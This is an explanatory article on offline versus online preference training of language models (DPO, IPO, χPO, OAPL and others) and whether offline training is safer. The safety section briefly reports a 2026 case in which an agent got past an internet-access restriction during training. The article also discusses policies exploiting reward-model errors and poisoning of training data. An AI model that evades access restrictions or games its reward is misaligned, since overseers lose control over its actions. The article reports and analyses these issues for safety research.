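Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, take preference labels from a separate model trained on the same comparisons. In controlled experiments, this model judged newly generated answers more accurately than a DPO policy's implied preferences did. Their method, DP3O, outperformed other offline methods on several tasks, including chat.

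Scoring answers separately does not always stop good and bad answers from becoming less likely together. In DRO, if the log-ratios of all the rated answers to a prompt fall, the value network can offset this by raising $V(x)$. In KTO, the penalty for making a good answer less likely and the gain from making a bad one less likely nearly cancel at first. Once the bad answer is very unlikely, reducing its probability further gains almost nothing, so KTO then discourages a joint decline. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that both can still become less likely if the learning rate is too high.

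χPO, which Audrey Huang and others introduced in 2024, changes the penalty itself. It adds a χ² divergence, which punishes large probability ratios much more heavily than the KL divergence does. In the loss, this replaces each $\log\rho$ with $\rho + \log\rho$, where $\rho = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Suppose that a rare answer's estimated reward is 1 higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's best policy makes the rare answer $e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as before, while χPO's makes it only about 8.8 times as likely. An error in the estimated reward can therefore do much less harm.

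χPO also breaks the tie in the table, with a loss of about 0.48 for Policy A and 0.53 for Policy B. But when both ratios are close to zero, $\rho$ adds almost nothing to $\log\rho$, and the loss again barely changes if the chosen and rejected answers become less likely together.

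## What is lost when a language model does not train on its own fresh output?

A language model that trains only on recorded answers usually ends up writing worse answers than one that keeps sampling new answers from itself and training on their scores, even when both models learn from the same human judgments. However, the samples can be fairly old without doing much harm, as long as the model wrote them itself and training replaces them from time to time.

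### The same preferences, used in two ways

DPO and similar methods train a model directly on recorded pairs of answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind measured how much performance is lost compared with training on the model's own fresh output. Their models were small by current standards, but researchers still debate the explanations they tested.

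In robotics, an online learner has an obvious advantage because it sees the real results of its actions. The online model in this study lacked that advantage because only a preference model, and no person, scored its new answers. The preference model had learned from the same recorded pairs as the offline model.

The researchers took four public datasets of compared answers, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. For each one, they trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters to stand in for human judges. It relabeled the recorded pairs and later judged the finished policies. A policy with 770 million parameters then learned from the relabeled pairs in one of two ways:

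- **Offline:** the policy trained on the pairs directly, using the loss from identity preference optimization (IPO).
- **Online:** a second preference model, the same size as the policy, first learned from the pairs. The policy then repeatedly wrote two answers to a prompt, this model picked the better one, and the policy trained on the new pair with the same IPO loss.

Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, which should have favored offline training. In both online and offline training, the win rate rose at first as the policy moved away from the starting model, then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in its training signal. At equal KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally won more often, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness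 and smaller for the other two.

### What does not explain the gap

An online model sees more varied answers during training. To test whether this variety explains the gap, the researchers saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them. It did little better than the ordinary offline policy, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online one. Without shuffling, the new policy would have repeated the online run exactly, because both started with the same weights. Light shuffling did not hurt the results, but heavy shuffling made them much worse.

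A hypothetical example suggests why the order of the training pairs matters. Suppose a model writes answer A about 60% of the time, B about 40%, and C and D one time in a million each. Training on a comparison of A with B changes what the model writes. Comparing C with D might double C's probability and halve D's, but it would hardly change the model's output. In an online run, the pairs change with the policy, so they always compare answers the policy is likely to write. In a shuffled log, many pairs come before the policy is likely to write their answers, or after it has stopped writing them.

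Training on better answers did not close the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained an offline policy on pairs of answers written by a finished online policy. The offline policy was only slightly better than the starting model and much worse than the policy that had written the data. Training helped more when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs of very different answers from later policies did not have this effect.

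The loss function might also have caused the gap, because IPO trains on the difference between two answers. To test this, the researchers replaced it with plain imitation of the better answer in each pair. The gap remained for two datasets but nearly disappeared for the chat data. With this loss, a policy trained on the shuffled online log matched the online policy, so here the variety of the data may explain most of the gap.

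Larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, narrowed the gap only slowly, and Tang and colleagues could not tell whether it would close. When the policies trained on the shuffled online log instead, the gap shrank considerably with policy size on two of three tasks.

### Better judges, worse writers

A policy trained on pairs can also rank any two answers by their log-ratios. The offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the recorded pairs the same way as the golden model. The online policies did so for slightly less than half, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better answers than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, those that ranked pairs more accurately did not write noticeably better answers.

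IPO, like DPO, can teach a policy to rank a pair of answers correctly while making both less likely. The preferred answers in the recorded pairs became less likely in every run, and the decline was steepest offline. High accuracy on recorded pairs is therefore a poor predictor of what the policy will write instead. None of the policies, online or offline, ranked pairs of their own new answers significantly better than chance.

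### Later comparisons

Several later studies found the same gap. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO with identical settings to train small models offline and online to summarize Reddit posts. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the original preference pairs picked the best and the worst. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the online model's summaries. Online training, with no new human judgments, also improved a model that had already completed offline DPO. The gap in win rate stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied.

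Zhang and colleagues compared offline DPO with a version that generated new answers in three rounds. The three-round version did better in models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) extended the comparison to tasks with answers that a program can check. It also tested GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an online method that samples several answers to a prompt and favors those that score above the group's average. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than offline DPO.

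### How much of the answer space do the data cover?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, explain part of the gap mathematically. They assume that the reference model wrote the recorded answers, and measure coverage by the largest factor by which a policy raises the probability of any answer:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

The guarantee for DPO requires this bound to hold for every possible policy, while the guarantee for online RLHF requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. In both cases, the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is the average squared error of the learned reward on the recorded answers. However, $C$ is never larger for online RLHF than for DPO, and it can be much smaller.

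Online training needs less coverage because it measures the KL divergence on the policy's own answers and so can limit it. If the reward model's scores always lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. Song and colleagues show with a three-answer example that DPO has no such limit. In a version of that example with numbers added here, the reference model writes the first two answers half the time each and never writes the third. The first two are equally good, with a true reward of 0, so the best policy leaves their probabilities unchanged.

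If $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO's implied rewards for both answers are too low by 0.01, each answer's probability is multiplied by $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. The DPO loss does not change, because the two errors are equal and cancel, but the KL divergence from the reference model becomes infinite. A real language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so its divergence would be finite, but it could still be very large.

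Song and colleagues tested a remedy called hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on the recorded pairs with DPO's loss and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh answers, which don't need to be scored. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL divergence fell from 69 to 49. PPO still had a higher win rate, so controlling the divergence closed only part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues point out that their online and offline runs used the same regularizer and still differed.

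Moving probability to answers that nobody rated can also improve a policy. Suppose a clerk can offer no refund, half a refund or a full refund, and a model represents the half refund as midway between the other two. Each offer starts with a probability of one third. Raters have compared only the first two and prefer the half refund. Training on this preference shifts probability toward larger refunds, which might leave the offers at 9%, 24% and 67%. Both rated offers are now less likely, but the policy is better if customers like a full refund best. Song and colleagues use a similar example to show that DPO can find good answers outside its data if the model generalizes correctly.

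### Why sample if no new information comes in?

Swamy and colleagues find the gap between online and offline training puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about human preferences than the pairs it learned from, and answers sampled from the policy add none. They prove that the two methods produce the same policy under ideal conditions, regardless of how much the data cover. Training must find the exact optimum, and the reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions.

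One explanation for why online training can outperform DPO is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one. To judge a route through a maze, a model only has to check that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall. To find the route, a policy has to pick the right direction in every cell. A reward model can therefore learn a simple rule from relatively few examples. Online training then searches only among policies that score well under that rule, while DPO has to learn the more complicated policy directly from the same examples.

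Several experiments support this explanation. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary from a batch nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple. Giving the online run almost three times as many prompts barely helped, so its advantage did not come from the number of samples.

The researchers also predicted that the gap would vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing. They first asked for summaries of only two words, and online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They then scored summaries by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A judge has to know the human summary to compute this score, and anyone who knows it can copy it. Online training brought no improvement here. These results fit the explanation but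 don't prove it. For example, a two-word summary also gives a policy less room to drift from its data.

Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with DP3O, an offline method that uses a separate preference model. It performed about as well as DPO with repeated sampling and took about 42% less training time. This suggests that much of offline DPO's shortfall comes from lacking a separate preference model.

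Results from Tang and colleagues' shuffled log are harder to reconcile with this view. A separate preference model had labeled every pair in the log, yet policies trained on those pairs with IPO still fell short on most datasets. For losses that compare two answers, both the source of the preference labels and whether the policy would currently write the answers seem to matter.

### Old answers of one's own

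Even training that developers call online often uses answers from a slightly older version of the model. Typically, one program generates the answers while another updates the model, and the first may be several updates behind. With identical weights, the two programs can still assign slightly different probabilities to the same text.

A language model seems to lose little performance when it trains on moderately outdated output. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* also tested *semi-online* DPO, which only occasionally updates the copy of the model that writes the answers. It came close to the results of fully online training. This is useful for agents that take a long time to finish a task, because training can continue while they work.

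With longer delays between generating answers and training on them, learning from bad answers can damage the rest of the model. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, changes the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its reward. A negative reward pushes the log-probability down, and there is no lower limit. An online model soon stops producing a bad answer, so these updates stop, but a stored answer stays in the training data, and each pass pushes its log-probability down further.

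Nicolas Le Roux and others addressed this in 2025 with *tapered off-policy REINFORCE* (TOPR). It trains on good answers at full strength but multiplies the update for a bad answer by an importance weight. This weight is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, capped at 1. If a bad answer's probability has fallen from 1% to 0.01%, its update is a hundredth as strong. The cap prevents the huge weights that make ordinary importance weighting unreliable.

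*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not use importance weights. The method, OAPL (optimal advantage-based policy optimization with lagged inference policy), gives each answer a fixed target, using the same formula as the regression method of Cheng and colleagues. But OAPL uses the outdated copy that wrote the answers as its reference model, and it estimates each prompt's value from the same group of answers it trains on.

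Suppose one of four answers is correct and earns a reward of 1, the other three earn 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The estimated value is about 0.48. The target probability is then about 2.8 times the old probability for the correct answer and about 0.38 times the old probability for each wrong one. Once the policy reaches these targets, further training on the same answers does not change it. OAPL can therefore reuse old answers for many updates without pushing the probabilities of the wrong ones toward zero.

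After a set number of updates, OAPL copies the current weights to the program that generates the answers and deletes all the old answers. Ritter and colleagues report effective training with lags of more than 400 updates, about 100 times as long as in earlier approaches. On competition mathematics, OAPL outperformed GRPO with importance weights. On a programming benchmark, it matched or beat DeepCoder, a public model trained with a modified GRPO, while generating about a third as many answers.

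These results do not show that a model can learn equally well from a fixed dataset, because OAPL trains on a continuing supply of answers written by earlier versions of the same model. Cheng and colleagues compare the two situations more directly by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same loss on different data. The table shows the model's average share of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks.

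| Training data | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Fixed dataset of a larger model's solutions and the starting model's answers | 38.3% |
| The current model's answers only | 41.8% |
| The current, earlier and starting models' answers | 42.7% |
| All of these | 44.6% |

Keeping old answers did no harm and may have helped, but never generating new ones lowered the score by several points. Recorded solutions were still useful when combined with the model's own answers. A program checked each new solution, unlike in the experiments with human preferences, so the online runs also received new information about which answers were correct. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fresh sampling alone.

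### A fixed set of programs

Code suits fully offline training because programming websites have stored many correct and incorrect solutions. Anand and colleagues used 8,321 Python programs for 609 problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all its tests, −0.1 if it failed some, −0.5 if it crashed or ran too long, and −1 if it did not compile. They compared each program with three others for the same problem and trained the models with a form of REINFORCE, an online method. They argue that this method can work offline because language models learn from human-written code in pretraining, so the stored programs resemble what the models would write.

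After training, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters solved 48% more simple Python problems on its first attempt, a Qwen model with 7 billion solved 15% more, and a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion solved 31% more. CodeLlama's results stayed low, perhaps because its pretraining data were less similar to the stored programs. A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, which was already good at these problems, did not improve. On a harder benchmark, the smallest model gained 1.7 percentage points on introductory problems and less than 1 point on the others. None of the models had been fine-tuned beforehand, so some of the gains may have come from imitating correct programs.

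Ten passes through the data took only 35 minutes to about six and a half hours on a single graphics processor, because training did not require writing or testing programs.

It was also unstable. At its best learning rate, the smallest Qwen model peaked after four passes, but by the seventh it could not solve any problems on the first attempt. Models from all three families collapsed similarly. Very low learning rates prevented the collapse, but the models then did not improve.

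Anand and colleagues traced the collapse to the log-probabilities of the tokens in the stored programs. The variance of these log-probabilities stayed below 0.12 in the slow, stable runs but exceeded 3,000 in two runs that collapsed. They recommend monitoring it and stopping early. The likely cause is the problem that TOPR addresses, since their loss keeps lowering the probability of the same incorrect programs and has no taper or KL penalty, but they did not test this. Their assumption that the stored programs resemble the model's own output also becomes less accurate as training changes the model.

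### Why fully offline training stayed rare

Language models can usually produce new training data easily. A robot has to move a real object and a sales bot needs a real customer, but a language model can answer a math problem entirely on a computer, and a program can check the result. Google's robot arms took months to make their grasping attempts. Cheng and colleagues generated a similar number of answers, 650,160, for the main experiments with their smaller model. Mistakes in such answers also do almost no harm, because nobody has to act on them.

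When no program can check an answer, a reward model can score it. Swamy and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers of the most capable models almost always trained a reward model and then used it for online training, despite the extra complexity. Because fresh answers were so easy to obtain, developers had little reason to accept the lower performance of offline training or the instability of token-level value functions.

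The case for training on fresh output is weaker when answers are hard to produce or score. A customer-service model can write a thousand replies to a complaint, but developers can't observe how the customer would have reacted to each one. An agent may work for hours before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Anand and colleagues add that developers often train code models only to pass tests, because measuring speed and security as well would slow down online training. Developers could score stored programs on all three measures before training starts.

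Swamy and colleagues expect offline training to fall further behind online training in long conversations and agent tasks, because planning many steps ahead is much harder than judging the result. They did not test this prediction.

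## Is training without live interaction safer?

Learning without live interaction is safer during training, because a half-trained policy never takes any actions, but it does not make the finished policy safe. The policy can fit its data well and still behave badly in use, and developers usually have to run it to find out.

### What offline training removes

The safety argument for offline training is strongest where a learner's mistakes have consequences outside the computer. Robots and medical treatments are the standard examples, but the argument now applies to language models that use tools. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past a restriction on its internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. A model that trains only on recorded tool use sends no requests while it learns,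 so it cannot bypass such a restriction during training, though it still could after deployment, when it has live tools.

Offline training may also just move the risk to an earlier stage. If agents with live tools produced the log, the risk was present while they produced it. Projects that alternate between offline training and data collection, as RECAP does with robots, take on some of that risk again in every round.

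Developers can also inspect a fixed dataset before training starts. They can remove dangerous behavior, check the rewards and keep an exact record of the data used to train the policy. This would help with the structured safety documentation that OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. But nobody can closely watch tens of thousands of hours of robot recordings, and a clean dataset does not show what a network will do in situations missing from the data.

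### Too much training on fixed preferences

A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward even if the reward never changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using one reward model in place of human judges and a second trained on the first model's labels. Optimizing a policy too far against the second model can lower the policy's score from the first. This is called *over-optimization*, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

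DPO and similar methods have no separate reward model to exploit, and they never train on the policy's own answers. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that these methods over-optimize anyway. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. SLiC's loss stops rewarding a wider margin between two answers once the margin reaches 1. They tested seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of method and model size, for a total of 63 configurations. GPT-4 compared each policy's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset.

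As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. Policies with a weak KL penalty usually did best after about 23,000 pairs, a quarter of a single pass through the data, and then got worse. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two losses, and showed little or none with the largest model. Each win rate is based on 256 posts and has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single score.

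The win rates fitted a formula from earlier work on training against a reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large as at the peak. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the match does not show that the two kinds of training fail for the same reason.

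Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the losses, which don't limit how much probability moves to answers nobody rated. They also suggest a link to Q-learning's overestimation of untried actions. If a language model's scores are Q-values, the value of a partial answer is a soft maximum over every possible next token, including tokens missing from the data. Suppose the reference model gives 99% probability to a familiar token worth 0.5 and 1% to an untried token overrated at 1.0. The soft maximum is about 0.51 with $\beta = 1$ but about 0.77 with $\beta = 0.05$, so the error affects the estimate much more when $\beta$ is small. This would explain why a weak KL penalty does more damage, but the researchers did not test the explanation directly.

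One possible cause of the decline was length, since policies trained on human preferences tend to write increasingly long answers. Correcting for length in the training objective did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

Later results also show that too much training on fixed data can damage a model. For example, the code models that Anand and colleagues trained on stored programs collapsed. HyPO reduces the drift but requires the model to generate text during training.

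### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Experiments with simulated robots seem to show the opposite. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. Many of the resulting policies outperformed both the policy that had produced the data and a policy trained to imitate it. A few outperformed policies trained on the true rewards.

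The table shows how many steps two of the robots lasted before falling, out of a maximum of 1,000. ATAC is an offline algorithm that is provably pessimistic. For the runs with wrong rewards, the researchers also deleted the transitions in which the robot fell, so the table includes, for comparison, runs with true rewards and the same transitions deleted.

| Data and method | Recorded behavior | Cloning | True rewards | True rewards, falls deleted | Zero rewards | Random rewards | Negated rewards |
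|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random movement, ATAC | 22 | 93 | 79 | 567 | 714 | 553 | 959 |
| Hopper, mediocre policy, ATAC | 457 | 541 | 808 | 840 | 1,000 | 999 | 998 |
| Walker, mediocre policy, ATAC | 840 | 895 | 977 | 990 | 1,000 | 998 | 1,000 |
| Walker, mediocre policy, CQL | 840 | 895 | 991 | 130 | 105 | 87 | 322 |

On the data from random movement, deleting the falls accounts by itself for most of the improvement over ordinary training with true rewards. It also seems to account for most of CQL's failure on the walker, because CQL did almost as badly with the true rewards once the falls were deleted.

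Li and colleagues attribute the good results to pessimism combined with a helpful bias in the data. A pessimistic learner gives a very low value to anything outside its data, so the policy avoids actions that might eventually lead there, a tendency they call a *survival instinct*. The data is biased because recording stops when a robot falls, so long episodes mostly show robots staying upright. A policy can stay within such data for a long time only by not falling.

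Suppose the negated reward is −1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying upright forever then gives a return of $-1/(1-0.99) = -100$. An online learner would soon discover that falling after ten steps gives about −9.6, because the fall ends the penalties. If an offline learner's data contain no falls and it values everything outside the data at −200, twice the worst possible return, it estimates the return from leaving the data after ten steps at about −190. Staying upright is therefore the better choice by its estimates, even though every step is penalized.

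Formally, the learner maximizes the return under whatever rewards it receives, with the constraint that it almost never leaves the data. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is nearly as good as the best one, the rewards hardly matter. The proof assumes that the learner is pessimistic enough and that the data cover the best policy's choices. It does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data.

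The effect disappeared where the data lacked this bias. In the simulated cheetah task, every episode lasts 1,000 steps however the cheetah runs, and policies trained on wrong rewards at best roughly matched cloning in most cases. The true rewards also mattered more when the data came from many different policies, because there were more ways to stay within the data. So although broad coverage helps a learner correct its value estimates, it also makes the learner more sensitive to bad rewards.

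This helps explain how pessimistic robot policies can stay close to their data while DPO's policies drift away. DPO has no term that penalizes answers nobody rated, so there is little reason to expect a chatbot trained with it to have a survival instinct.

A labeling mistake need not be disastrous for safety, and a policy may learn to avoid danger without any examples of it. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 datasets of simulated robots with safety costs. They removed every transition that had a cost and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The policies did about as well as the best specialized safety methods and generally incurred few costs, except on tasks involving moving in circles. The researchers call these results preliminary.

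The same experiments suggest that rewards may affect a policy less than developers think. If a policy would have behaved the same way with every reward set to zero, its good behavior is no evidence that it learned what the rewards were meant to teach. Lowering the rewards for a common behavior may also fail to discourage it. For this reason, Li and colleagues warn that relabeling the rewards cannot easily correct social biases in the data.

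They recommend training with wrong rewards as a routine check. Their measure of the data's bias is

$$\frac{J^*}{J^* - J_{\text{worst}}},$$

where $J^*$ is the estimated best return and $J_{\text{worst}}$ is the lowest true return among policies trained on the three kinds of wrong rewards. If the best return is 100 and the worst of these policies earns 80, the measure is 5. If that policy earns nothing, the measure is 1, and the rewards matter a great deal. Calculating it requires running the policies, however.

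### Tampered records

Inspection must also catch deliberate changes to a dataset, known as *data poisoning*. Logs from customers or public websites are especially vulnerable because strangers write part of them. Live training has a similar weakness. Microsoft's chatbot, for example, learned from hostile users. A fixed log at least gives developers time to look for tampering, but if they miss it, an offline learner will train on the false records in every pass and collect no new experience that might contradict them.

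Robustness to wrong rewards gives only limited protection against an attacker who can alter the data. If the policy mostly follows the recorded behavior, the attacker may achieve little by changing the rewards but could do more by changing the recorded behavior. Pessimism does not help much against this, because it discourages actions that are missing from the data, and the false records are part of the data.

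Researchers have designed algorithms for datasets in which an attacker has changed some of the transitions, or added or removed some episodes. Li and colleagues point out that most of these algorithms require an upper limit on the amount of corruption, which someone with a log from an unknown source may not know. Keeping careful records of who collected the data and how they cleaned it is a simpler precaution.

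### Choosing a policy without running it

Training usually produces many candidate policies, from different settings and stopping points, and some will be much worse than others. Off-policy evaluation becomes unreliable when a candidate differs greatly from the behavior policy. Training statistics are not a good substitute. In the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking recorded pairs predicted the quality of a policy's summaries well. IPO's accuracy correlated slightly with quality because larger models did better on both, but there was no such correlation among models of the same size.

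For this reason, much of the evidence for offline methods depends on live trials. For most of their algorithms, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings on each combination of dataset and rewards. They ran the resulting policies, chose the setting with the highest true score, and trained new policies with it. Even the policies trained on wrong rewards therefore benefited from the true rewards, which were used to choose their settings.

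Even a few live runs can give misleading results. In one case, a pessimistic algorithm called PSPI averaged 101 points over two training runs on hopping data with its chosen setting, but 59 over ten new runs with the same setting.

### What a limited live test can find

Critics of purely offline development can reply that a small number of supervised trials reveal faults that no amount of logged data would show. If a new policy makes a harmful mistake in 5% of its episodes, in a situation the behavior policy never reached, the log contains no record of the consequences. But sixty independent trials of the new policy have about a 95% chance of showing the mistake at least once.

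Durkin and colleagues trained policies on records from conventional controllers of a simulated chemical reactor that makes plastics. When they ran the policies, some settled slightly away from the target or performed poorly near it. The researchers added a second network that estimates the penalty for each action and adjusts the policy's choice to reduce it. With this correction, offline reinforcement learning could outperform conventional control and remained stable in all three test scenarios. The simulator made these tests harmless, but the researchers note that accurate simulators are expensive and don't exist for most plants.

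Small tests mainly find common faults. Sixty trials without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of nearly 5%, and ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials. Average behavior is also a poor guide to how a model responds to deliberate attacks. Hostile prompts could draw bad output even from conditionally trained models that usually behaved well.

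The reply is a convincing argument for testing, but not for letting a policy learn by trial and error from the start. During live training, a policy that is still changing takes thousands or millions of actions in the world, while a test can use one finished policy with restricted tools and a person ready to stop it. Offline training is therefore most valuable for robots, medical treatment and agents with powerful tools, where an early mistake can do serious damage. It matters much less for a model that only answers math problems.
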